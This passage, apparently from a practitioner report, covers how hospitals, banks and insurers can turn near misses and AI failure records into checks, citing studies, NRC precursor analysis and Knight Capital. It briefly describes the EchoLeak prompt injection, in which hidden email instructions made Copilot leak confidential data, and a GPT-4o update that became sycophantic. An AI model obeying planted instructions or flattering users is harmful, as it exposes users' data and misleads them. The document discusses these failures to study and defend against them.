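The investigator then has to ask the nurse why the dose looked wrong, because the log wouldn't show the reason. Perhaps the hospital requires nurses to compare every morphine dose with a printed range, and the nurse did so. Or perhaps the nurse happened to be in the room when the doctor said "five".

Most hospital reporting systems will contain both kinds of near miss, so the investigator has to separate them. The investigator can do this by imagining the same error on a night shift with a different nurse. If a rule or piece of software would still have stopped it, the barrier worked by design.

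If the printed range stopped the dose, the hospital should find out how often that barrier works and make sure that nobody drops it to save time. It should still deal with the error, since a nurse who has to catch twenty wrong doses a month will eventually miss one. If the nurse caught the dose only by overhearing the doctor, the hospital has no working barrier. It should respond as it would to an actual overdose, by quickly adding a barrier and looking for other patients who may have received a wrong dose.

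Many cases fall in between. An experienced nurse may question odd doses out of habit, which is more reliable than overhearing a conversation, but the hospital loses that check when the nurse leaves. The hospital could make the habit a rule.

### Why a lucky escape feels safe

People tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, and much lower for the failure.

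In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take a risk. Its members did not necessarily think failure was less likely, but the risk felt smaller to them.

A harmless outcome is usually weak evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital considers it equally likely that a certain AI error harms 20% or 50% of the patients it reaches, so it estimates the risk of harm at 35%. After the error reaches one patient without harming them, the estimate should fall only to about 32%.

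How people describe a near miss also matters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. A report headed "Patient almost received ten times the morphine dose" is therefore more useful than one headed "Dose corrected, no harm", which is just as accurate but encourages the more dangerous reading. A hospital could also have someone rate the potential harm before learning how the event ended. The study's experiments used invented or simplified choices, so they don't show how large the effect would be among staff who review AI errors.

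### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety programmes assume that minor events and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing minor events also prevents serious accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents and published his conclusions in the 1930s. For every major injury, he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Drawn as layers, these numbers form a triangle with the major injury at the top.

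Heinrich's ratio has not held up well. Yorio and Moore (2018) review the dispute in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Heinrich's original data no longer exist in a form others can check. A healthcare study by Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio, though other studies found proportional ratios. Later authors also changed the triangle's layers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes a four-layer version with 600 unsafe acts at the base.

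Evidence is also mixed on whether minor and severe events share causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found the same causes behind both and another that found different ones. Safety and Health Magazine's *Examining the foundation* reports that in the late 1980s, General Motors safety director Taubitz and his colleagues noticed that the exposures that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to convince because they believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would also eliminate deaths.

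The largest tests come from American mines, which must report certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore followed more than 25,000 mines for 13 years. Mines with more incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next, and more severe incidents were stronger predictors. However, whether the triangle appeared depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity.

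*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, allowing for hours worked. Each additional near miss raised the odds of a fatal event in the following year by 3%, so ten more near misses would raise them by about a third. Injuries that required time off raised the odds by 2% each, and less serious reportable injuries by 4%. Permanently disabling injuries, which should be the best predictor if the triangle is right, had no statistically significant effect, but they may have been too rare for the study to detect one.

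These results give limited support for collecting near-miss reports. The near misses included roof falls and underground explosions, which can kill people, so the finding may not extend to trivial errors. Yorio and colleagues also tested prediction, not causation. A badly run mine could have more of both kinds of event without one leading to the other. In the year after a fatal event, mines reported 67% more near misses. Some mines may have become more dangerous, and staff may also have become more willing to report.

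A bank, insurer or hospital can still learn from minor events if it sorts them by the harm they could have caused. Suppose an insurer's AI system misspells 300 customers' names and cites the wrong exclusion in four letters, and staff correct all the errors. Eliminating the misspellings would cut the error count by almost 99% but do little to prevent wrongful refusals. Each wrong exclusion deserves its own investigation because it could have led the insurer to refuse a valid claim.

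### Giving each near miss a probability

After a hospital sorts events by potential harm, it still has many that could have killed someone, and some came much closer than others. *Precursor analysis*, used in nuclear safety, estimates the probability that each near miss would have ended in an accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a programme since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that an expert committee had recommended the approach a year earlier, and that the programme began shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Plants must report failures of safety equipment by law, and the NRC keeps inspectors on site who would notice if a failure went unreported.

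Analysts start with a risk model of the plant. It contains event trees, which begin with a problem such as a loss of outside power and then branch at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Each branch has a probability. The calculation for a near miss goes like this:

1. Mark everything that failed in the real event as failed.
2. Leave everything that worked at its ordinary probability of failure, because it might not have worked.
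3. Allow for the chance that the crew could have repaired or worked around the failures.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in damage to the reactor core.

The second step corrects the mistake people made in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments because it gives no special credit for a good outcome. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

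The highest value on the NRC's list of past near misses is 0.4, for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The next highest is 0.3, for an event at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. A power failure affected the plant's instruments, which wrongly showed enough water in a steam generator, so the operators didn't act promptly. Both values are probably rough, because the early risk models were crude. But a loss of power at a Texas plant in 2024 scored 0.000004, and a simple count would give it the same weight as Browns Ferry.

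Most reports turn out not to matter much. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports. Analysts dismissed 141 at the first screening and found nine precursors among the other 24. They identified a tenth precursor without a report. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

A plant can also have a precursor even when no event has occurred. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, it may have been useless ever since the last test it passed. Analysts calculate the added risk for that whole period and look for times when other equipment was also out of service. A hospital could do the same with its checks. If a dose limit fails a test on 30 June and last passed on 31 May, someone should review June's orders, even if nobody has reported an injury.

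Here is how the calculation might look for three near misses at an invented hospital, with the morphine case first:

| Near miss | What else had to go wrong | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse catches a tenfold morphine dose. | The nurse misses it (0.25) and the patient is injured (0.80). | 0.20 |
| A pharmacist catches a drug to which the patient is allergic. | The pharmacist misses it (0.20), the nurse misses it (0.50) and the patient has a serious reaction (0.50). | 0.05 |
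| A clerk notices that an AI summary has left out a follow-up scan. | The clerk misses it (0.10), the family doctor misses it (0.20) and the delay causes harm (0.50). | 0.01 |

The three probabilities add up to 0.26 expected harms. If the hospital repeated these three events 100 times, it would expect about 26 injuries. The chance that at least one of the three patients would have been injured is slightly lower, about 25%, because a repeat with more than one injury adds each injury to the total but counts only once towards this chance. The morphine case accounts for 77% of the total, so it should come first.

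The probabilities for the barriers can come from records or from tests. In its early years, the NRC's programme divided the number of failures observed at plants by an estimate of how many times the equipment had needed to work, including in tests. A hospital could put 40 wrong doses into a training exercise, and if nurses missed 10, the estimated probability of a miss would be 0.25. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.40. That uncertainty alone would put the estimate for the morphine case anywhere between 0.11 and 0.32. Nurses may also be more alert in an exercise than on a busy ward. Clinicians would probably have to estimate the chance of injury from published cases and their own experience.

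People may catch fewer errors than a manager assumes, as the study of harmful AI advice in Kenyan clinics suggested. If the nurse had caught the morphine dose only by overhearing the doctor, the chance of missing it might be 0.90 instead of 0.25, and the probability of harm would then be 0.72.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the barriers fail independently. A pharmacist and a nurse who both trust the same AI-written allergy list will tend to miss the same errors. In that case, the hospital should multiply by the chance that the nurse misses an error *the pharmacist has already missed*, which may be close to 1.

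Sattison considers a mature risk model essential to such a programme, and no hospital or bank has a risk model for its AI systems as mature as a nuclear plant's. A difference between 0.05 and 0.06 would therefore mean nothing. The method is still useful for separating events near 0.2 from events near 0.01, and it makes people write down which barriers they rely on.

### What a postmortem of an AI failure contains

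A hospital can't investigate every near miss in depth, so it should write postmortems for the ones with the highest probability or the least familiar causes. Besides the five-part breakdown, a postmortem needs a timeline, the possible causes with the evidence for and against each, and the results of a search for similar cases. It should end with changes that have an owner, a date and a test. It should also list the evidence nobody could find, or later readers may mistake a guess for a finding.

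AI makes the causes harder to establish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They adapted it from methods for investigating human error, and much of it also suits simpler systems. It sorts causes into three groups, shown here with possible causes of the morphine error:

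| Group | What it includes | Possible cause | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model | A recent update made the note-taker worse at hearing numbers. | Change log, exact version, test results before and after |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | An alarm drowned out the doctor, and the system couldn't open the patient's earlier orders. | Audio, record of what each tool returned |
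| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The system transcribed "five" correctly but then changed it to a more common dose. | Transcript, intermediate outputs, final draft |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in what a system does, without implying that it thinks like a person. One event can have causes in all three groups, and each cause may need a different remedy. The vendor can reverse the update, and the hospital can give the system access to earlier orders.

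An incident may have no single root cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together. An investigator who tested each change separately could have missed the cause.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should include, such as a redacted log, from what a firm should keep in case investigators need it, such as the complete log. Much of the rest of their list, such as exact versions and change logs, belongs in any good failure record. For agents, they add the tools and their versions, and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. For a shopping agent, that would include the contents of the basket. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to try to reproduce the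 failure.

Investigators should keep any reasoning that the model wrote out before it answered. This reasoning can reveal a false assumption, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so it needs support from other evidence.

Outsiders rarely get most of the information needed to analyse an incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The logs, the written reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences aren't public, so outsiders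 can't judge how well the fix works either.

A firm that rents its model may have the same difficulty with its own incidents. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The appeals desk reversed the burst-pipe refusal 78 days after the AI recommended it. By then the vendor could have had no records left, and the insurer would have had only what it had saved itself.

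Ezell and colleagues propose the framework but did not test whether it helps investigators find the right causes. They acknowledge that it omits causes specific to particular industries, so a lender would have to add its own, such as a credit bureau changing the meaning of a code.

### Knight Capital: from cause to requirement

Few firms publish a full postmortem of an AI failure, but regulators have described some failures of ordinary automation in detail. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The software followed fixed rules that programmers had written and was not AI, but an AI agent that can act without approval could fail just as quickly.

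The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities markets regulator, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced the same day that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software divided each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now send orders endlessly if anything switched it on.

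In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on these warnings before the market opened at 9:30.

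The eighth server then turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen didn't show the limit, and it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

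"Install code more carefully" would be a poor conclusion, because nobody can test it. A testable requirement describes what must happen under a particular condition, so that a person can create the condition and see whether it does. The SEC named several missing controls, which could become requirements like these:

| Finding | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One server had old code. | Trading can't start unless every server runs the approved version. | Leave old code on one test server and try to start. |
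| Nobody compared the orders going out with those coming in. | The software stops if it sends more shares than the customer ordered. | Disable the counter and submit an order for 100 shares. |
| Nobody acted on the 97 emails. | An error about the order software reaches a named person, who must resolve it before the market opens. | Send one such error at 8:01 and time the response. |
| The $2 million limit stopped nothing. | New orders stop when an account reaches its limit. | Push a test account over its limit. |
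| Staff changed the software while it was still trading. | Staff disconnect a faulty system before they try to repair it. | Run an unannounced drill. |

The second requirement is probably the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the software went wrong. It would apply equally to a faulty counter, a bad installation or an AI agent that misread its instructions. A bank could similarly require that an AI system never send more refusal letters than there are refused applications.

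Knight could have learned this from an incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It didn't examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised Knight for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". A firm can avoid such narrow fixes by testing each proposed requirement against a different failure that causes the same kind of harm. Checking the test data would not have helped on 1 August 2012, but a firm-wide limit on losses or positions might have reduced the damage in both cases.

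The SEC did not report how many emails like these Knight's staff received on ordinary mornings, so the need to read them may seem more obvious after the loss than it did at the time. If there were dozens and each one delayed trading, staff would soon learn to dismiss them, as doctors do with poorly targeted drug alerts. Knight would have had to check months of old emails and count how many pointed to a real fault before deciding which ones should delay trading.

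## Turning records into checks

The SEC's account of Knight Capital yields requirements from a single failure. A year of records at a large insurer may contain hundreds of failures, along with duplicates and complaints that turn out to be mistaken. Writing a rule for each record would produce more rules than anyone could maintain, and many of them would flag good outputs. A more manageable procedure has six steps:

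1. Remove duplicates.
2. Have experts confirm what the right output was.
3. Group the failures by cause.
4. Choose a type of check for each group.
5. Set a threshold for any check that produces a score.
6. Decide what happens when the check fires.

### From records to groups

Suppose the invented insurer has 500 failure records from the past year. Merging records that share a claim number leaves 380 cases. In 90 of these, a letter cited a withdrawn exclusion because of the same faulty line in a prompt. The insurer counts these as one failure that occurred 90 times, which leaves 291 distinct failures. If it counted all 90 separately, a check that recognised only that exclusion would seem to catch almost a quarter of the failures.

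An assessor then decides each case blind, as with the overrides, and writes down the output the system should have produced. Suppose the AI was right in 131 cases and wrong in 160. The 131 correct outputs are worth keeping because somebody has already mistaken them for errors, and a check may wrongly flag them too.

Experts also make mistakes, and a wrong answer is hard to find later. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) scored AI models on six kinds of document work from financial firms. One answer key listed a client as meeting certain legal size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja investigated only because a result looked implausible. A second assessor should therefore decide a sample of the cases independently,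 including some that look easy.

The insurer groups failures by cause, using the methods described for postmortems, because failures that look alike may need different checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed runs by AI agents, includes 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification". Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. Looking up whether a stated fact exists would help with the fabrications, but not when an agent had been given the wrong task.

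In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers that AI agents had given to questions about company finances. In 145 of them, the evidence was missing, wrong or didn't support the answer. Another 32 used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation. For example, one agent working out how significant a Caterpillar division was divided the division's revenue by the wrong total and got 19.1% instead of 17.5%, although it had retrieved both totals. Only two errors came from arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, so a check that only redid the sums would have caught almost none of them. Nobody reviewed the language model's labels, but a few mislabelled cases wouldn't change that conclusion.

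The largest group isn't always the one to start with, so an insurer should also consider how often each kind of error leads to a wrong decision and how much harm could follow. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of AI models on insurance claims, the models most often misjudged what had happened and what had caused it. When GPT-5.6-Sol made such an error, its final decision was wrong in 42% of cases, compared with 63% when it misjudged whether the contract and claim were eligible.

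The insurer's 160 wrong outputs might divide like this:

| Group | Failures | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommended refusal on an incomplete file. | 50 | Fixed rule |
| The letter misstated what the documents contained. | 45 | Model that judges outputs |
| The claim was unusual but resembled earlier wrongful refusals. | 25 | Retrieval of similar past cases |
| The answer depended on judgement, such as whether a repair was reasonable. | 25 | Routing to human review |
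| The fault was a one-off that the insurer has since fixed, such as the faulty prompt. | 15 | Regression case |

### Rule or judgement?

Fixed rules are predictable and inexpensive to run, but they can't settle questions that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but it can't settle whether a conflict is material. If the firm leaves both questions to code, the check may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict without anyone judging what it contains.

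Rhodes had four language models decide which of 832 such conditions code could settle. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on regulatory text. On a set of rules for AI agents, they tended to make the same mistake of leaving judgements to code. The error rates are approximate because the reference labels for the real rules also came from a language model, but people who know the policy should still decide what code can settle.

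Organizations can test a proposed rule by changing the fact it depends on and checking that the result changes. They can also reword the record without changing its meaning and check that the result stays the same. The rule must also use a field that the AI system can't edit. For example, a rule that requires a plumber's report is useless if it relies on a box that the AI ticks.

AI outputs still need to be checked even when the prompt warns the model about known mistakes. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models on 171 questions and explicitly instructed them to avoid mistakes that earlier tests had revealed. The instructions helped, but on average 47.5% of the answers still contained an error.

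### Fixed rules

A fixed rule applies the same condition to every output, such as a maximum dose or a list of permitted products. It works well when the organisation already has the information needed to spot the error. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), two of OpenAI's smaller models recommended products that weren't in the guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. Checking each recommendation against the product list would catch these errors, whichever model made them.

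*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system at Amazon Pharmacy that turns prescribers' directions into standard instructions for patients. Mistakes in these directions can be fatal, for example if a patient takes a weekly dose of methotrexate every day. A trained model extracts the dose, frequency and other parts of the direction. Five fixed rules then stop the system from suggesting an instruction if, say, the frequency is missing or something conflicts with the drug database.

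Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million past directions but without such rules. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the other model made about 1.5 times as many errors that could have become near misses as MEDIC did. But in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC's rules allowed an answer, the other model made 0.58 times as many. MEDIC's advantage therefore came from leaving the difficult cases to a technician.

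MEDIC also compares what a technician types with the prescriber's original. Pais and colleagues tested this function on real near misses, errors that pharmacists had sent back for correction, and it flagged 95.1% of them. It performed less well in live use. During the pharmacy's trial of the whole system, near misses involving directions fell by 33%, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

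Rules miss whatever the people writing them didn't anticipate. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes this point about filters on AI systems' actions, which block only the violations that the filter's model of the system can predict.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a simulated radiology department. Six AI agents wrote records for synthetic patients in 1,638 runs. In almost half of the runs, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung. With ordinary access permissions alone, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Adding 11 fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules could check whether a source existed and belonged to the right patient, but not whether an outside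 doctor's statement was correct.

Rules can also cause false alarms. In the same simulation, the rules blocked 125 acceptable actions, and half of those blocks came from one rule that rejected any claim about status that had no defined check. Rejecting everything unfamiliar can make the useful flags harder to find among the false alarms.

### Regression cases

A regression case is a past failure stored as a test that every new version of the system must pass. It contains the frozen input, the confirmed answer and a description of what counts as passing. The wording of a letter will vary, so the test might require only that it state the correct exclusion and the right to appeal. The insurer runs these tests before it releases a new model or prompt, so they don't catch errors in live outputs. They suit faults that someone has fixed but that a later change could bring back.

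One successful run proves little, because a language model's answers vary. A new version that gets a case wrong one time in five still has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row. Ahuja repeated each task three times at settings meant to reduce variation. When the task was to compare several documents, the answers matched exactly in only 53% of comparisons between runs. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 got one case entirely right in a single run, but only 32 met a stricter standard that included accuracy across every case and run.

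A regression case can also be too narrow. A new version might pass the burst-pipe case only because it now pays every claim that mentions a pipe. The insurer should store a few variations, including one in which the plumber's report confirms a gradual leak and refusal is correct.

### Retrieval of similar past cases

Some failures are too varied for a single rule to catch but still resemble one another. A retrieval check searches the records for cases like the new one and shows them to a reviewer or adds them to the AI system's instructions. An adjuster about to refuse an unusual water damage claim might see three similar refusals that the appeals desk reversed, along with the reasons for each reversal.

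*COVE* (2026) describes an automatic version that stores each past failure under a simple signature: the length of the input, the type of task and whether it asks for things such as numbers. The record also contains the fix that worked and how often it has succeeded. When a new input has the same signature, the system adds the fix to the prompt if it has worked more than half the time. *COVE* reports that correcting prompts in advance raised the share of readable outputs from 0% to 100% on prompts that had previously produced unreadable ones. That was a formatting problem, and a wrongful refusal is much harder to fix with a standard instruction. The threshold would also allow a fix that had been tried only once and worked.

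The main danger is that cases can look similar but have different causes. For example, two claims may both mention corrosion, but only one may lack a plumber's report. The search should also return similar decisions that were right, because an adjuster who sees only wrongful refusals will begin to think every refusal is wrong.

### Models that judge outputs

A language model can compare an output with its sources and look for contradictions. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

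Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft recommendations on 500 insurance applications and then had the same model criticise the drafts. One restaurant stated that it served no alcohol, but its attached menu listed a full bar. The draft recommended standard cover, and the critic flagged the contradiction. The critic caught 87% of the real problems, and about one flag in eight was a false alarm. Recommendations to accept risks the insurer should have declined fell from 18 to 5. Neither the draft nor the critic fully identified that a daycare centre on one property triggered a special rule. Experts had validated the cases in advance, and Roy and Singh treat their results as the best an insurer could expect in practice.

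In FinVerify's tests, a judge had to accept or reject 357 answers from financial agents, and it accepted 120 of the 190 wrong ones. FinVerify, which uses a language model to organise the evidence and code to apply checks for each cause of error, accepted only 21 of the wrong answers. But it also rejected 65 of the 167 right answers and reached no decision on another 33, so people would have had to review more than half of the right answers. The comparison favours FinVerify because it could read filing tables that the judge couldn't, and because its error categories came from the same 190 wrong answers.

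In the radiology simulation, adding a language model as a judge alongside the fixed rules further reduced serious errors, from 16.7% of runs to 13.2%. But with both in place, 68% of the blocks were unnecessary. Eminovic and colleagues also tried a more capable judge with two of the agents, but it did not reduce errors further. In the runs with a misleading document, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited that document as their source, so they would have looked well supported to any judge.

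A judge may also share the blind spots of the system it judges. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), the technology executive Elena Kvochko says, "You don't want AI to grade its own work." Using separate models helps only if they make different mistakes. When all four models agreed that code could settle a condition in Rhodes's rules for AI agents, they were wrong about 17% of the time.

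An organisation can also train a judge model on past outcomes. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, used 73,987 cases from New York and California in which patients had appealed to an independent reviewer. The best model predicted the reviewers' decisions with an AUC of 0.889. Many case descriptions contained the reviewer's conclusion, so Gartner first trained another model to extract only the facts known before the appeal. Otherwise, the predictor could have learned to rely on phrases such as "should be overturned".

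Gartner warns against treating these predictions as judgements about whether a denial was appropriate, because past decisions contain biases. An insurer could still use such a model to choose which denials to review again. But the model would have been trained only on denials that people appealed, so a low score would not prove that a denial was right.

### Routing to human review

Some outputs should go to a person because the answer depends on judgement or because a miss could be fatal. An organisation can select them by type, value or the AI system's stated confidence.

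Ahuja measured how much review the last method could save. Reviewers had to check all the output of a plain tool that stated no confidence, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could start with the least confident answers and stop after 49%, while aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. Having the tool also review its own work reduced the share to 44% but took more than twice as long as the plain tool. Reviewers who relied on these figures would have left too many errors in 3 of 20 tests without the self-review and 4 of 20 with it.

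A model's stated confidence can also be almost useless for spotting errors. On summaries of real company filings, it had an average AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. A bank should test stated confidence on its own outputs before letting anyone skip checking the high-confidence ones.

Human review can fail too, as it did when the Kenyan clinicians adopted harmful advice. A flag that describes the suspected problem and shows the relevant document is more useful than a warning alone, because it gives the reviewer something specific to verify.

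### One failure from each industry

*Insurance.* Claim 20418, for the burst pipe, belongs with refusals made on an incomplete file. Suppose the insurer checks last year's 600 refusals under exclusion 4(c) against the rule requiring a plumber's report. The rule would have flagged 240, and the appeals desk reversed 30 of those. At least one flag in eight would therefore have pointed to a likely error, and probably more, since many customers didn't appeal. Some customers never called a plumber, so the rule can't block their claims indefinitely. It triggers a request for the report, and after 14 days an adjuster decides with whatever is on file.

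*Banking.* An AI system summarises a small company's accounts for a loan officer and reports the profit from 2024 instead of 2025. The officer notices just before approving the loan. The bank finds eleven similar cases and writes a rule that checks whether each figure comes from the period its lending policy requires. If a figure fails the check, the summary goes back to the system for one correction. If it fails again, the summary goes to an analyst. When the bank tests the rule on old cases, the rule wrongly flags companies whose financial year ends in March, because it was written as if every financial year ended in December. The bank changes the rule to read the closing date from the accounts. It also keeps the original accounts as a regression case.

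*Healthcare.* The AI note-taker that wrote 50 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg needs two checks. A single maximum dose would have stopped this order, but it would also flag patients who properly receive high doses for severe pain every day. The hospital's pharmacists set a lower limit for patients with no recent opioid orders and a higher one for the rest. For the second check, a language model extracts the dose from the transcript, and code compares it with the dose in the draft. This would catch the error if the system had transcribed "five" correctly and changed it later. If the system had transcribed the dose wrongly, only the dose limit could catch the error. When either check flags a dose, the doctor has to retype it, because a "confirm" button would be too easy to press.

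### Most candidate rules failed

These rules all came from people who studied the failures. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether software could draft useful rules from failures. Its system checks each action that an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect. In the main experiment, an AI seller negotiated with simulated buyers, some of whom tried to make it break its policies. The researchers had instructed the seller to be easily led so that it would fail often.

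After each failure, a language model drafted a rule. The system then ran six test conversations with and without the rule, three with difficult buyers and three with ordinary ones. To pass, a rule had to catch at least one bad action, leave no violations in the trial and block no additional acceptable actions. It also had to either block more violations than before or not reduce the number of successful negotiations.

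Only three of the 26 candidates passed, counting each draft and its revision as one. Of the 23 rejected, 20 still had violations in their trials, 13 blocked more acceptable actions, and 12 caught nothing; some failed for several reasons. One failed rule sensibly told the seller to reject unverified claims of authority, but it stopped no violations in its trial. All three successful rules concerned the privacy of payment details.

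Shi and colleagues then tested the rules on 60 new buyers, using Alibaba's Qwen-plus model and a set of basic rules that always applied:

| Learned rules in use | Difficult conversations with a violation | Ordinary conversations with a false alarm | All conversations that ended in a deal with no violation or false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0.0% | 54.4% |
| All 26 | 28.9% | 13.3% | 46.7% |
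| The three that passed | 31.1% | 0.0% | 57.8% |

The three rules prevented almost as many violations as all 26, without the false alarms in ordinary conversations. But they blocked some acceptable actions by the seller when buyers were difficult. With Claude as the seller, the same three rules reduced violations from 52.8% to 25.0%. Most of the reduction came from privacy cases, and the rules did little to prevent other kinds of failure.

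Selecting rules this way is probably worthwhile, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps. The difference in false alarms between using all 26 rules and using only the chosen three varied widely across three repetitions and could be due to chance. The entry test may also have been too strict. It rejected a rule if any violation remained in its trial, even if the rule might have prevented half of the violations. A bank could accept such a rule and add another for the rest.

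The clearest success involved duplicate orders. The system learned from one failure to block an order for a product if the same supplier had not yet delivered an earlier one. The agent placed duplicates in all 12 risky cases without this rule and in none with it. All 12 normal orders still went through. The rule needs little judgement because the order records show whether an earlier order is outstanding. A bank could use the same approach for duplicate payments.

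### Which studies used real failures

The violations in this experiment came from invented buyers and a deliberately weak seller. Most of the other studies also used invented or selected cases:

| Study | Material | Real failure records? |
|---|---|---|
| Pais and colleagues | Errors that pharmacists had sent back | Yes |
| Gartner | Appeals against health insurers | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues | Recorded errors by AI agents on public test questions | Partly |
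| Ahuja | Synthetic documents and real company filings | No |
| Roy and Singh | Selected underwriting cases | No |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Synthetic patients | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Simulated buyers and orders | No |

The real records don't quite match the task either. The Amazon Pharmacy records concern directions that technicians typed, and Gartner's appeals include denials made with or without AI. None of these studies followed a bank or insurer as it turned its own failure records into checks on AI outputs.

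Testing a check on invented errors can make it look better than it is. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, fixed checks caught all 12 errors the researchers had planted and raised no false alarms on 12 clean reports. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74%. Researchers also tend to plant errors they have already thought of, which are the ones a fixed check is most likely to catch.

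### Setting the threshold

Many checks score each output and flag those that reach a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more good outputs. An organisation should choose the threshold on one half of its confirmed cases and test it on the other half, as Ahuja did. For tools that cited sources and stated their confidence, a threshold chosen with full knowledge of the errors would have meant reviewing 40% of the output instead of 49%.

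Suppose a bank's AI produces 100,000 outputs a month and 1% of them are wrong. A check catches 60% of the errors and flags 3% of the good outputs:

errors flagged: 1,000 × 60% = 600

good outputs flagged: 99,000 × 3% = 2,970

total flags: 600 + 2,970 = 3,570

Only 17% of the flags are real errors, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The check can still be a bargain. If a review costs $20 and catching an error avoids a loss of $500, then:

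review cost: 3,570 × $20 = $71,400

loss avoided: 600 × $500 = $300,000

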